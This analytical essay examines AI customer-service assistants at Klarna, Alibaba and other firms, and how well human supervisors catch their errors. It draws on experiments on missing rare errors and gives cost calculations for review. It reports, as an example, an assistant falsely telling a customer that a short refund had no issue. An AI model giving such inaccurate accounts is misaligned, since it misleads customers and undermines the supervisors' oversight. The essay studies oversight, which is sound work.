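Klarna had already removed one form of supervision by then. Before the launch, it used a "co-pilot" that helped representatives, whereas the new assistant answered customers by itself. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna monitored the assistant's mistakes very closely and aimed for them to be rarer and less severe than those people make, but he gave no error rate.

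The nearest substitute is the drop in repeat inquiries, which OpenAI attributes to greater accuracy. This is a reasonable measure because customers who get a wrong answer often come back, but it misses those who believe the wrong answer and those who give up.

Equal satisfaction is harder to interpret, because the assistant and the representatives weren't answering the same questions. Suppose two-thirds of chats are easy and one-third are hard. Representatives satisfy 90 per cent of customers with easy questions and 70 per cent of those with hard ones. The company then gives all the easy chats to an assistant that satisfies 80 per cent of those customers. The assistant now scores higher than the representatives, who are left with only the hard chats and score 70 per cent, but overall satisfaction has fallen from 83 to 77 per cent.

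According to CX Dive (2025), Klarna said in its report for the first quarter of 2025 that customer satisfaction had not dropped after it introduced its AI assistant. If that covers all service customers, Klarna reduced human involvement and kept up quality, as measured by customer surveys. But customers can be satisfied with a wrong answer, and people still handled about a third of the chats.

### The change of course in 2025

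On 14 February 2025 Siemiatkowski posted on X that "in a world of AI nothing will be as valuable as humans", and promised that Klarna would become the best at offering customers a person to speak to. DesignRush, a business news site, reproduces the post. In May he told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again.

Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reported Klarna's return to hiring people as a reversal after the AI approach had led to "lower quality". In a longer quotation in PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor when organizing this" and that the result was lower quality. He didn't say whether "this" meant the assistant, the cheap outsourced representatives, or the whole arrangement. His next sentence was about investing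 in the quality of human support.

Other details fit the second or third meaning at least as well. heise online's *After AI offensive* notes that several thousand outsourced representatives had been serving Klarna's customers all along, and that Siemiatkowski wanted to replace them with Klarna's own staff, starting with a small pilot group. A week after the Bloomberg interview, he denied any retreat. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *Klarna CEO*, that the new staff would handle demanding conversations that Klarna had previously outsourced, and that the assistant was getting more work. He also admitted that he tends to predict changes within three months that will probably take three years.

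Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs, that customers complained of generic answers, and that the company had laid off representatives who knew it well. The last point conflicts with Siemiatkowski's statement that Klarna employed no representatives, unless Leggett meant the suppliers' staff. The complaints are plausible, but neither she nor Klarna said how many there were.

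So Klarna changed who its human representatives were and made them more important. That doesn't mean the assistant had failed, and there is no evidence in these accounts that Klarna gave the assistant's existing work back to people.

### Whether Klarna's assistant became more accurate

Language models improved greatly after February 2024. Klarna later repeated several of its measures, which allows a rough check of whether its figures improved too.

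| | February 2024 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work done, in full-time representatives | 700 | about 800 | 853 |
| Share of service chats | two-thirds | two-thirds | – |
| Satisfaction compared with people | on par | the same | on par |
| Repeat inquiries | 25% fewer | 25% fewer | – |
| Time to settle a request | under 2 minutes | 2 minutes | – |

Only the figure in the first row changes, rising by 22 per cent. Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025) presents the latest figure and $60 million in savings as signs of how AI had transformed Klarna's service. But Klarna's active users grew by 32 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to CX Dive. The assistant could have done the extra work without becoming more accurate, simply because more customers were asking for help.

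The unit, one person's worth of work, is also inconsistent. In the first month, 2.3 million conversations counted as the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 each. In May 2025, Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with about 800 people, or about 1,600 each. An errand may take more than one conversation, or Klarna may have changed how it converts chats into people. Either way, the rise from 700 to 853 is a poor measure of anything except volume.

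Siemiatkowski said this was because the questions had become harder. At first the assistant couldn't tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, but by 2025 it could. If it kept the same satisfaction score on harder questions, it had improved in a way the table can't show. Part of that improvement probably came from Klarna giving the assistant access to the reasons for refusals, rather than from a better model.

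Klarna's reported saving of $60 million should also be treated with caution. Its spending on customer service and operations rose from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, and Leggett wondered how far the company had managed its reported savings to look good before its shares went on sale in September 2025. But a growing company can save money even as its costs rise. Klarna's active users grew by 32 per cent, so its spending per active user fell by about 10 per cent (1.19 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.90). The $60 million would be a saving relative to what Klarna would have spent without the assistant.

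Klarna's figures for 2026 mostly cover the company as a whole. With its results for the last quarter of 2025, it said its headcount had fallen 49 per cent in three years. That number is often mentioned alongside the assistant, as in Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*, but the headcount never included outsourced representatives. In November, Klarna (2026) reported that it had 122 million active users and that transaction costs had risen 3 per cent while sales rose 10 per cent. Transaction costs are the costs of processing payments, credit and funding, so they don't measure customer service either.

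Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, which its directors signed in February 2026, says the company surveys customers after a chat or call with first-line support, asking whether their problem was resolved and how satisfied they were. Klarna therefore has a resolution rate for customers who answer, but the report's description of the survey doesn't include results. The report also says that customers can ask for a person when the assistant can't resolve a problem, and that quality assurance teams evaluate how suppliers treat vulnerable customers. Klarna substantially reduced its use of representatives, but it seems to have kept transfers to people and quality checks. CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs* (2026) quotes Siemiatkowski as saying that more of the remaining jobs would be about relationships with merchants and consumers.

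### Job cuts at Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs after introducing a voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised. It conceded that it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors and that the jobs were not redundant.

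This was a mistake about how many people the bank needed, and it could have happened with a very accurate assistant. The number of representatives a company needs is roughly

N = V × (1 − c) × t / h

where V is the number of calls a month, c is the containment rate, t is the average length of a transferred call, and h is the time each representative spends on calls in a month. With 100,000 calls, a containment rate of 60 per cent, 10 minutes a call and 100 hours per person, a bank needs about 67 representatives. Suppose the assistant improves and contains 70 per cent, but calls rise to 125,000, and the transferred calls now take 12 minutes because the easy ones have gone. The bank then needs 75.

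Accuracy affects the number of human agents needed only indirectly. Better answers raise the share of contacts that end without reaching an agent, and may reduce the number of calls because fewer customers call twice. Successfully discouraging people from calling would have the same effects. The bank and the union disagreed about the number of calls, and neither published how often the assistant was right.

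Salesforce made a far larger reduction. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in a 2025 podcast that the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because its AI assistants meant it needed fewer people. A spokesperson said that it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs, such as sales, and no longer needed to fill every support vacancy. The reduction is good evidence that Salesforce's managers trusted the assistants with a lot of work, but weaker evidence that they were right to, because Salesforce sells the same technology to other companies and its own help site serves as an advertisement.

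The three companies' results show that by 2025 assistants could settle a large share of ordinary requests without a person approving each reply. They don't show how often customers got a wrong answer, because none of the figures above counts errors in reviewed conversations. A company could properly compare the assistant with its representatives by assigning similar requests to them at random, then having reviewers mark the results without knowing which was which.

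### A survey of withdrawn assistants

News reports favour dramatic cases, so a survey might give a fairer picture. Sinch (2026), a Swedish company that sells messaging and calling infrastructure to businesses, commissioned one in January and February 2026. An outside panel supplied 2,527 senior decision makers from ten countries and six industries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch announced that 74 per cent of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI assistant that was already talking to customers.

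The 74 per cent figure applies only to companies that had put an assistant into service. Sinch found that 62 per cent had one live, so the figure for the whole sample would be about 46 per cent (0.62 × 0.74). Sinch asked whether the company had "ever" rolled back or shut down an assistant because of a "governance failure" (*Production is where the real story starts*, 2026). A company that returned to an earlier version for an afternoon would answer yes, as would one that abandoned the project. Few can have given up on assistants altogether, since 98 per cent of respondents' companies were increasing their investment.

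About 31 per cent of companies said they had withdrawn an assistant over exposed personal data, 21 per cent over false statements or risk to the brand, and 17 per cent because they couldn't trace what it had done. These are shares of all the companies that answered, including those that hadn't withdrawn an assistant. Among withdrawals alone, the shares are about 41 per cent for data exposure, 28 per cent for false statements or brand risk, and 23 per cent for untraceable behaviour.

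A more accurate model would do most to reduce false statements and less to prevent data exposure, as in the case of Meta's reset links. If a company can't reconstruct what happened and withdraws its assistant for that reason, the model may not have made a mistake.

Sinch found that 81 per cent of companies that described their controls as fully mature had withdrawn an assistant, compared with 74 per cent overall. This could mean that companies with better controls had more failures, but Sinch prefers the explanation that they noticed more of them. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* repeats that explanation as a possibility. One result in Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) fits it: 77 per cent of technical leaders reported a withdrawal, compared with 69 per cent of business leaders, who may hear less about withdrawals.

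Sinch's data don't rule out other explanations. A company may have built strong controls because an earlier assistant failed. Companies with mature controls may also run more assistants, which would make them more likely to answer yes when asked whether they had ever withdrawn one. If each channel, such as web chat or WhatsApp, had a 36 per cent chance of a withdrawal, a company with three channels would have a 74 per cent chance of at least one, rising to 83 per cent with four channels. Sinch found that, in financial services at least, firms with more mature controls had also got further with deployment.

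Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it has a commercial reason to play down both models and controls. It concludes that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicts success better than anything else it measured. Its evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between that satisfaction and how confident companies felt about deployment, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch reports that 75 per cent of the confident companies had also withdrawn an assistant, so the correlation is weak evidence of which assistants worked.

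In the survey, 35 per cent of companies said the main effect of a failure was a heavier load on representatives. When an assistant that handles two-thirds of chats goes offline, representatives have three times as many to answer. A company that has cut staff because the assistant usually handles those chats may therefore hesitate to switch it off, even when it knows something is wrong.

### What service leaders plan for their staff

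According to DesignRush, 2026 research by Gartner, a firm that surveys service managers, found that 31 per cent of customer service leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by the first quarter of 2027. It also found that 85 per cent were expanding what their representatives do.

ITPro writes that Sinch's result echoes an earlier Gartner analysis, which suggested that companies were backing away from AI in customer service and rehiring people. The two surveys are compatible, but they measure different things. A company can switch off an assistant for a week without hiring anyone, and it can lay off representatives while keeping every check on the assistant. Gartner's 31 per cent also combines completed layoffs with planned ones, which a company may reverse, as Commonwealth Bank did.

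Plans to cut staff don't show that managers think assistants have become accurate enough, either. Gartner found in the same research that 91 per cent of service leaders were under pressure from executives to introduce AI in 2026, so some of them may be cutting jobs before they know how well the assistant works. The 85 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because DesignRush doesn't specify whether representatives with wider duties are checking the assistant's work or doing something else, such as selling subscriptions.

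## How well human supervisors correct a failing assistant

Representatives who supervise a company's AI assistant can miss its failures or fail to put things right. The best evidence from live service comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a large randomised experiment at Taobao, the online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba.

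### The Alibaba experiment

Alibaba built the assistant around a language model in May 2024. It identified what the customer wanted, asked follow-up questions and carried out the company's standard procedures. Alibaba allowed it to handle only standard requests, which made up 5.8 per cent of the chats in the experiment, and representatives handled the rest.

Each of the assistant's chats had a supervisor, who could watch it on a separate screen and take over at any time. Alibaba also ran two alarms. One looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests the assistant couldn't handle. When either went off, the chat passed to the supervisor, who had to finish it.

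In one chat, a customer who had paid 653 received a refund of only 598. The assistant replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The representative who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't included in the refund request, and arranged for the customer to get the rest.

For the first two weeks of August 2024, all 647 representatives in the experiment worked without the assistant. From 15 to 31 August, 302 randomly chosen representatives supervised it while still answering their other customers, and the other 345 answered every chat themselves. The data cover 680,676 chats. Wang and colleagues compared how much each group's results changed between the two periods, which removes the effects of lasting differences between representatives and of unusually busy days.

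The experiment compared a supervised assistant with people. No customers dealt with an unsupervised assistant, so the experiment does not show how much worse the assistant would have done alone.

### Faster service, lower ratings

On standard requests, chats became about 15 per cent shorter. The published figure of 16.8 per cent is a difference in logarithms. Customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

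Alibaba also measures the share of customers who return within seven days about the same problem. This share rose by 2.3 percentage points on standard requests, which was not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five, so the result doesn't show that the assistant solved as many problems as people did. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

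Results varied widely between chats, which the averages don't show. A supervisor or an alarm ended the assistant's part in about 65 per cent of its chats. To see how well these takeovers worked, Wang and colleagues paired each chat with a similar one that a representative in the other group had handled from start to finish. They matched the chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the representative's past performance, and how annoyed the customer sounded in the first message.

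| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm for a request beyond the assistant | 44.1% | 21% longer | no clear change | no clear change |
| Alarm for a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 50% longer | up 6.0 points | down 0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in before any alarm | 12.3% | 10% longer | down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | down 0.52 |
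| Nobody took over | 35.0% | 48% shorter | no clear change | down 0.86 |

The lengths in the table are again converted from logarithms. The published figure for chats without a takeover is 64.6 per cent shorter.

Supervisors did best when the assistant had reached its technical limits. Customers in these cases waited longer than customers served by a person throughout, but gave about the same ratings and were no more likely to come back. Since this was the largest group, supervision improved service a lot, at least if the assistant would otherwise have kept failing.

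Supervisors did much worse when they took over after the assistant had already frustrated the customer. But there were few such chats, and when each type of chat is weighted by its share, about two-thirds of the overall fall in ratings came from chats in which nobody took over.

Those customers made repeat contact no more often than customers who had dealt with people, so Wang and colleagues think they disliked how the assistant communicated. That is plausible, but repeat contacts miss customers who give up or believe a wrong answer, as they did at Klarna. Whatever the reason, supervision didn't prevent low ratings from customers who never reached a supervisor.

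### Why late takeovers went badly

The alarm for frustration tended to go off late in the chat, when the customer was already very annoyed. The other alarm and the supervisors' own decisions to take over usually came much earlier. Wang and colleagues argue that a late takeover leaves the representative with an angrier customer and also makes the representative try less hard.

The measures of effort cover only what happened after the takeover. Representatives sent an average of 8.9 messages to customers who had set off the frustration alarm, compared with about ten in other takeovers, and replied slightly more slowly. A language model rated the representatives as taking the initiative in 44 per cent of these chats, compared with about 57 per cent of the others, and as asking fewer useful questions and offering poorer solutions. They showed about as much empathy as in other takeovers.

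Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological theory that people stop trying when they have come to expect that nothing they do will help. A representative who opens a chat full of angry messages may decide they cannot fix it, apologise, and move on to someone easier to help.

Some of the evidence for this is weaker. Wang and colleagues also take it as a sign of low effort that representatives contributed only 43 per cent of the exchanges in these chats, compared with 65 per cent after a technical alarm. But a late takeover would lower their share however hard they worked. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that the assistant handled about seven exchanges with a frustrated customer before the representative took over, compared with three before a technical alarm. The representative may also have had fewer questions to ask, since the customer had already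 answered several.

The pay scheme could be another reason. For non-standard requests, Alibaba paid representatives by the number of chats and adjusted the total for quality. Wang and colleagues mention no quality adjustment for standard requests. Representatives earned the same for these whether they or the assistant finished the chat, so they had little reason to persist with a difficult one. But pay alone can't explain why they made less effort with angry customers than in other chats they took over.

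### What the comparisons leave open

Alibaba assigned representatives to the two groups at random, but it didn't randomise which chats set off an alarm. The comparisons between types of takeover therefore depend on the matching, which uses only what was known at the start of each chat.

The comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the assistant and the late takeover. Two customers may open with the same polite question about a missing coupon, even though one has an easy problem and the other has a hard problem and a short temper. The second is more likely to set off the frustration alarm and would probably have given a human agent a lower rating too, whereas the matched chats include both kinds of customer.

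Chats without a takeover were probably easier than average, since neither the alarms nor the supervisor had detected a problem. The bias here should therefore raise ratings instead of lowering them. Customers still rated these chats much lower than similar chats with people, which makes this result more convincing.

The advantage of stepping in early is also less certain than it looks in the table. Supervisors may have chosen chats they thought they could save. Assuming the estimates are independent, the gap in ratings between early takeovers and those after a frustration alarm (0.52 against 0.93 points) could easily be due to chance, though the gap in repeat contacts is much less likely to be. Alibaba could find out whether stepping in early helps by setting the frustration alarm to go off earlier in a random half of chats.

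Customers rated only 17 per cent of chats, but the proportion was the same in both groups, which is reassuring for the overall result. In the matched comparisons, they rated 23 per cent of chats in the frustration category and 15 to 17 per cent in the others, so angry customers may have been more eager to give their opinion.

Supervising was also a small part of the job. The 302 representatives supervised about 11,500 of the assistant's chats in 17 days, or roughly two a day each. Someone who supervises an assistant all day might get better at it with practice, or might get bored.

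The assistant dates from 2024. A newer model would probably need fewer technical takeovers, the kind supervisors handled well. It might also frustrate fewer customers, but some would still be angry about a correct refusal or a late parcel. As assistants improve, supervisors could therefore rescue a smaller share of the chats they take over, even if they are as skilled as before.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

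Most of the assistant's chats at Alibaba needed a person, so supervisors had good reason to pay attention. They would have less reason to watch an assistant that fails in only one chat out of a hundred.

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation in factories and aircraft often leaves people with a job they can't do. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Companies therefore install alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

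Even an alert operator may see no sign of a growing fault, because automatic controls can compensate for it until it is too large to control. Bainbridge therefore recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously. An assistant built on a language model often fails without any obvious sign, since its wrong answers can sound exactly like its right ones.

Operators who have watched a machine for months instead of running it may also have lost the skills needed to run it, and they usually have to take over at a difficult moment. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people, because their operators get the least practice. She also noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, whereas a representative who takes over a chat has to read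 it while the customer waits.

### Experiments with rare targets

Psychologists have tested a related problem by asking people to search for something that is seldom there. In a typical experiment, participants look for a T among many Ls, or for a knife in X-ray images of luggage. People might miss 10 per cent of targets when the target appears in half of the images, but 30 or 40 per cent when it is rare.

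Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why. They used two standard measures:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of real targets that a person reports, F is the share of target-free images in which they report one, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. d′ measures how well the person can tell images with a target from images without one, and c measures how much evidence they require before they report a target.

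Suppose a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct answers, measured by d′, is 2. With a neutral threshold (c = 0), they catch 84 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 16 per cent of correct answers. If they start to require stronger evidence before flagging an answer, so that c rises to 0.8 while d′ stays at 2, they wrongly flag only 4 per cent of correct answers but catch just 58 per cent of errors.

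Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) showed no reliable change. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not clearly differ from novices.

The true effect may be smaller than reported. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results, and Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 per cent of the time. The two explanations suggest different remedies,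 since a break may help a reviewer whose mind wanders but not one who has become too reluctant to report an error.

### How far this applies to reading chats

Searching for a letter takes a few seconds and needs no knowledge of refund policy, unlike reviewing a chat. The closest experiment to reading chats is in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), where people processed 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the emails, depending on the participant, and were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate.

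This finding supports the idea that people also miss rare problems in text, but a participant in the 1 per cent group would have seen only about three attacks. The study had just 33 participants, all students, according to the security company Kaspersky.

Caruso and colleagues found that people became much stricter about what they counted as a target when they learned after each image whether they had been right, presumably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. Transcript reviewers seldom get immediate feedback, so the effect could be weaker for them. In some experiments where people categorized items without feedback, they instead counted more things as targets when real ones became scarce. A reviewer who hardly ever sees a false promise might similarly start to flag clumsy wording.

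Supervisors may therefore miss errors in chats because the errors are rare, but nobody has shown how large this effect is in customer service. There is better evidence that people miss errors in AI systems' work for other reasons.

One reason supervisors fail to correct an assistant is that they check the wrong things. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI coding assistant. The assistant's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden fault that the available tests didn't catch, and sometimes had a fault that made the tests fail. Participants readily noticed the faults that made tests fail. They often missed the hidden faults while feeling very confident, because they made only general checks or misread the evidence of a fault.

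In earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, Dissanayake and colleagues heard how people come to monitor it less. One person stopped checking the system's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another watched YouTube while a coding assistant worked. Some deliberately checked less because a task didn't matter much, but others realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention.

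Giving supervisors more information doesn't necessarily help them catch an assistant's errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an assistant that answers questions by operating a computer. Participants missed small but important errors when they used a long display of every step. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the assistant's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

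Experts can also miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors who reviewed the drafts caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. Customer service representatives who approve AI drafts do similar work, although medical messages are probably harder to check than an answer about a parcel.

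### Whether better assistants make supervision riskier

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes the stronger argument that more accurate AI systems may raise the cost of checking, because their errors are rarer and people miss a larger share of rare errors. This is reasonable as a claim about the supervisor's task, but it doesn't follow that customers are worse off.

Suppose an assistant makes errors in 5 per cent of chats and its supervisors miss a fifth of them, leaving uncorrected errors in 1 per cent of chats. If a better assistant makes errors in 1 per cent of chats and its less alert supervisors miss half of them, uncorrected errors fall to 0.5 per cent. Even if the supervisors missed every error, the figure would only return to 1 per cent. Customers would be worse off only if the share of errors that supervisors miss rose by a larger factor than the assistant's error rate fell.

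A more accurate assistant could still leave supervisors with many errors to correct if the improvement was small, or if the company used the assistant for many more requests. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI-assisted development triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency makes 50 per cent more harmful approvals. A company that extends its assistant from answering questions about opening hours to handling refunds may also see more harmful errors, even if its error rate falls.

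Supervisors prevented errors in 4 per cent of chats in the first example and 0.5 per cent in the second. That is a fall of seven-eighths, while the assistant's error rate fell by four-fifths, so the supervisors caught a smaller share of the errors. A company that assumes this share is constant will overestimate how much its supervisors protect it.

### Earlier alarms and clearer failures

The Alibaba results suggest that companies should bring in a person before the customer becomes angry. For example, an alarm could go off when a customer repeats a question rather than when they start to complain. Earlier alarms would also lead people to take over more chats that the assistant would have finished successfully. At Alibaba, representatives already took over about two-thirds of the assistant's chats, so a much more sensitive alarm would have left it with little to do.

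Companies can also make failures easier to see, as Bainbridge recommended. If the assistant claims to have sent a refund and the payment system has no record of one, software can put a warning next to the message. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest that such warnings would help supervisors catch failures, since participants readily caught faults when a test failed. But the company has to know in advance which failures to test for.

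Asking reviewers a different question may help them catch rare errors. Becker and colleagues, whose work is discussed below, describe a study in which people no longer missed rare targets more often than common ones when they had to pick the item that looked most like the target, instead of deciding whether there was one. Reviewers could similarly pick the most doubtful chat out of ten. However, somebody would still have to decide whether that chat contained an error, and when a follow-up experiment added this second step, people again missed more targets when they were rare.

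### Planted errors

Airport security staff get regular practice at spotting rare targets. Software inserts fake images of guns and explosives into the X-rays of real bags, and displays a message as soon as the screener finds one. A company could do the same by mixing chats that contain known errors into the ones its reviewers read.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this method on students searching for letters. In one experiment, planted targets raised the share of real targets that participants found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent, without a significant increase in false alarms. Participants seemed to do better because targets felt more common, rather than because they received feedback.

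Other remedies have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier experiments that tested remedies such as slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also caused more false alarms.

A serious limitation of planted errors is that they may train reviewers to catch only the kinds of errors that are planted. In another of Becker and colleagues' experiments, 67 students looked for both T and O, but the planted targets were always the same letter. The students got better at finding that letter but not the other. If this holds for chats, a company that plants invented discounts will train its reviewers to notice those, but they will keep missing outdated return deadlines, and the company can't plant errors it hasn't thought of.

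Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company can avoid most of this problem by planting errors only in transcripts for review, where customers won't see them, and telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. The company also learns what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, which it needs to know to judge whether supervision is worth its cost.

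### Specialist supervisors or mixed duties

Alibaba's representatives divided their attention between supervising the assistant and answering their own customers. Wang and colleagues discuss whether a company should give the two jobs to different people.

Specialists might notice frustration sooner and take over more willingly. But they would spend their days with customers the assistant had already failed, which could be exhausting, and they might gradually forget how to handle ordinary requests. Kraus and colleagues raise a similar question about any representative left with only the difficult cases. The work may be more interesting, or more tiring without easy questions as a rest. They give no evidence on which effect is larger.

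Mixed duties had a benefit at Alibaba. Representatives who supervised the assistant received ratings 0.09 points higher than those who did not on non-standard requests, which the assistant never handled, and their chats were slightly shorter. They switched away from these customers less often and spent about six seconds less per chat doing other things. Wang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had freed some of their attention. The quality bonus may also have contributed, because it gave them a reason to concentrate on these chats.

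The improvement was only 0.09 points, but it was across 94 per cent of all chats. This was enough to offset the much larger fall in ratings on standard requests, and average ratings over all chats showed no significant change. The customers who received better service were different from those who received worse service. A company that looked only at its overall rating would not see that customers with standard requests had become much less satisfied.

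The experiment didn't include specialist supervisors, so their advantages remain a guess. Bainbridge suggested letting factory operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift. In customer service, a representative could supervise the assistant for half an hour and then answer customers without it for a while. This would keep their skills in use and limit the time they spend watching, without requiring them to supervise and answer customers at the same time.

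## Calculating how much supervision a given error rate justifies

Companies pay for the time spent on each check, whether or not the checker finds an error. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Fix What's Wrong with Customer Service*, the business professor Christian Terwiesch argues that AI tools get companies about 80 per cent of the way, and that the expense starts when they add a person to cover the rest. The third premise of the argument for dropping supervision is that the remaining errors cost less than employing that person. A simple calculation can test this premise, using the error rate and three other numbers.

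### When checking every conversation pays

Let p be the share of conversations in which the assistant makes an error, d the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and r the cost of one review. On average a review prevents a loss of p × d × L, so checking every conversation pays when

p × d × L > r

The break-even error rate is therefore r / (d × L). The dollar figures from here on are invented for illustration. If a review takes four and a half minutes and a representative costs $20 an hour, r is $1.50. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of errors.

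| | Loss of $20 per error | Loss of $500 per error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break-even error rate | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| Loss prevented per review when 10% of conversations go wrong | $1.20 | $30.00 |
| Loss prevented per review when 1% go wrong | $0.12 | $3.00 |

A better model that cuts errors from 10 to 1 per cent doesn't change the decision in either column. When an error costs $20, full review isn't worth $1.50 at either error rate. When an error costs $500, full review still prevents losses worth twice its cost at the lower rate. With these figures, the improvement makes full review unnecessary only for errors that cost between $25 and $250.

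Factories have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming published it in 1986. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting a part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists several assumptions behind the rule, including that a defective part always makes the finished product fail its test, so the factory eventually learns about every defect. Customer service has no such final test, and customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain, so a company that estimates p from complaints will underestimate it.

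The loss is even harder to estimate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) considers a mistake that only requires somebody to redo a five-minute task. At $20 an hour that costs $1.67, and full review wouldn't pay even if the assistant got every conversation wrong. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which is about content moderation software, uses a broader measure that counts the future business a company loses when errors drive customers away. Neither measure includes what the customer loses. A customer who gives up an $80 refund they were owed may cost the company nothing, so counting only the company's costs will justify less supervision than also counting the customer's $80.

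A better model may also prevent errors more cheaply than human review. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* found that, on difficult maths questions, models that reason before answering were worth their extra cost once a mistake cost more than $0.20, ignoring the longer wait. The threshold may differ for service conversations, but a human review costs much more than 20 cents.

The case for reviewing the $500 errors is also fragile. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the saving falls to exactly $1.50 if reviewers catch 30 per cent of errors instead of 60, which is plausible given how often people miss rare ones. Reviewers can also replace a correct reply with a wrong one. If they spoil a share h of the correct replies, and a spoiled reply costs as much as any other error, full review pays only when

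[p × d − (1 − p) × h] × L > r

Even with d back at 0.6, full review is then no longer worthwhile once reviewers spoil slightly more than three in every 1,000 correct replies. A more accurate assistant leaves reviewers more correct replies to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

### Checking only the riskiest conversations

Selective review finds far more errors per conversation checked if the company has a useful warning sign. For example, if 10,000 conversations have an error rate of 1 per cent, software might flag 500 that contain 60 of the 100 errors.

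| | Check all 10,000 | Check the 500 flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of reviews | $15,000 | $750 |
| Errors caught | 60 | 36 |
| Break-even loss per error | $250 | about $21 |
| Net saving if an error costs $500 | $15,000 | $17,250 |

Selective review catches fewer errors than full review, but if the conversations are chosen well, it saves more money even at $500 per error. Reading the other 9,500 conversations would cost $14,250 and prevent only $12,000 in losses, so it would save money only if each error cost more than about $594. At $500 per error, full review is still better than no review.

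The other 40 errors never reach a reviewer, so more careful reviewing would not catch them. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) makes this point about a similar arrangement, in which a cheap screening model decides what a more expensive model should review. It also states that screening saves money only if it costs less than the reviews it avoids. Here the software avoids 95 per cent of reviews, so it saves money compared with full review if it costs less than about $1.43 per conversation.

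These figures depend on how well the flags separate failed conversations from successful ones. In the Princeton tests, most models' own confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures on airline tasks. If the flags were no better than chance, the 500 conversations would contain about five errors, and the break-even loss would return to $250.

A company also has to review some unflagged conversations to estimate how many errors the software misses. In this example, about one unflagged conversation in 240 contains an error, so finding even 20 errors would take about 4,750 reviews, assuming the reviewer caught every error.

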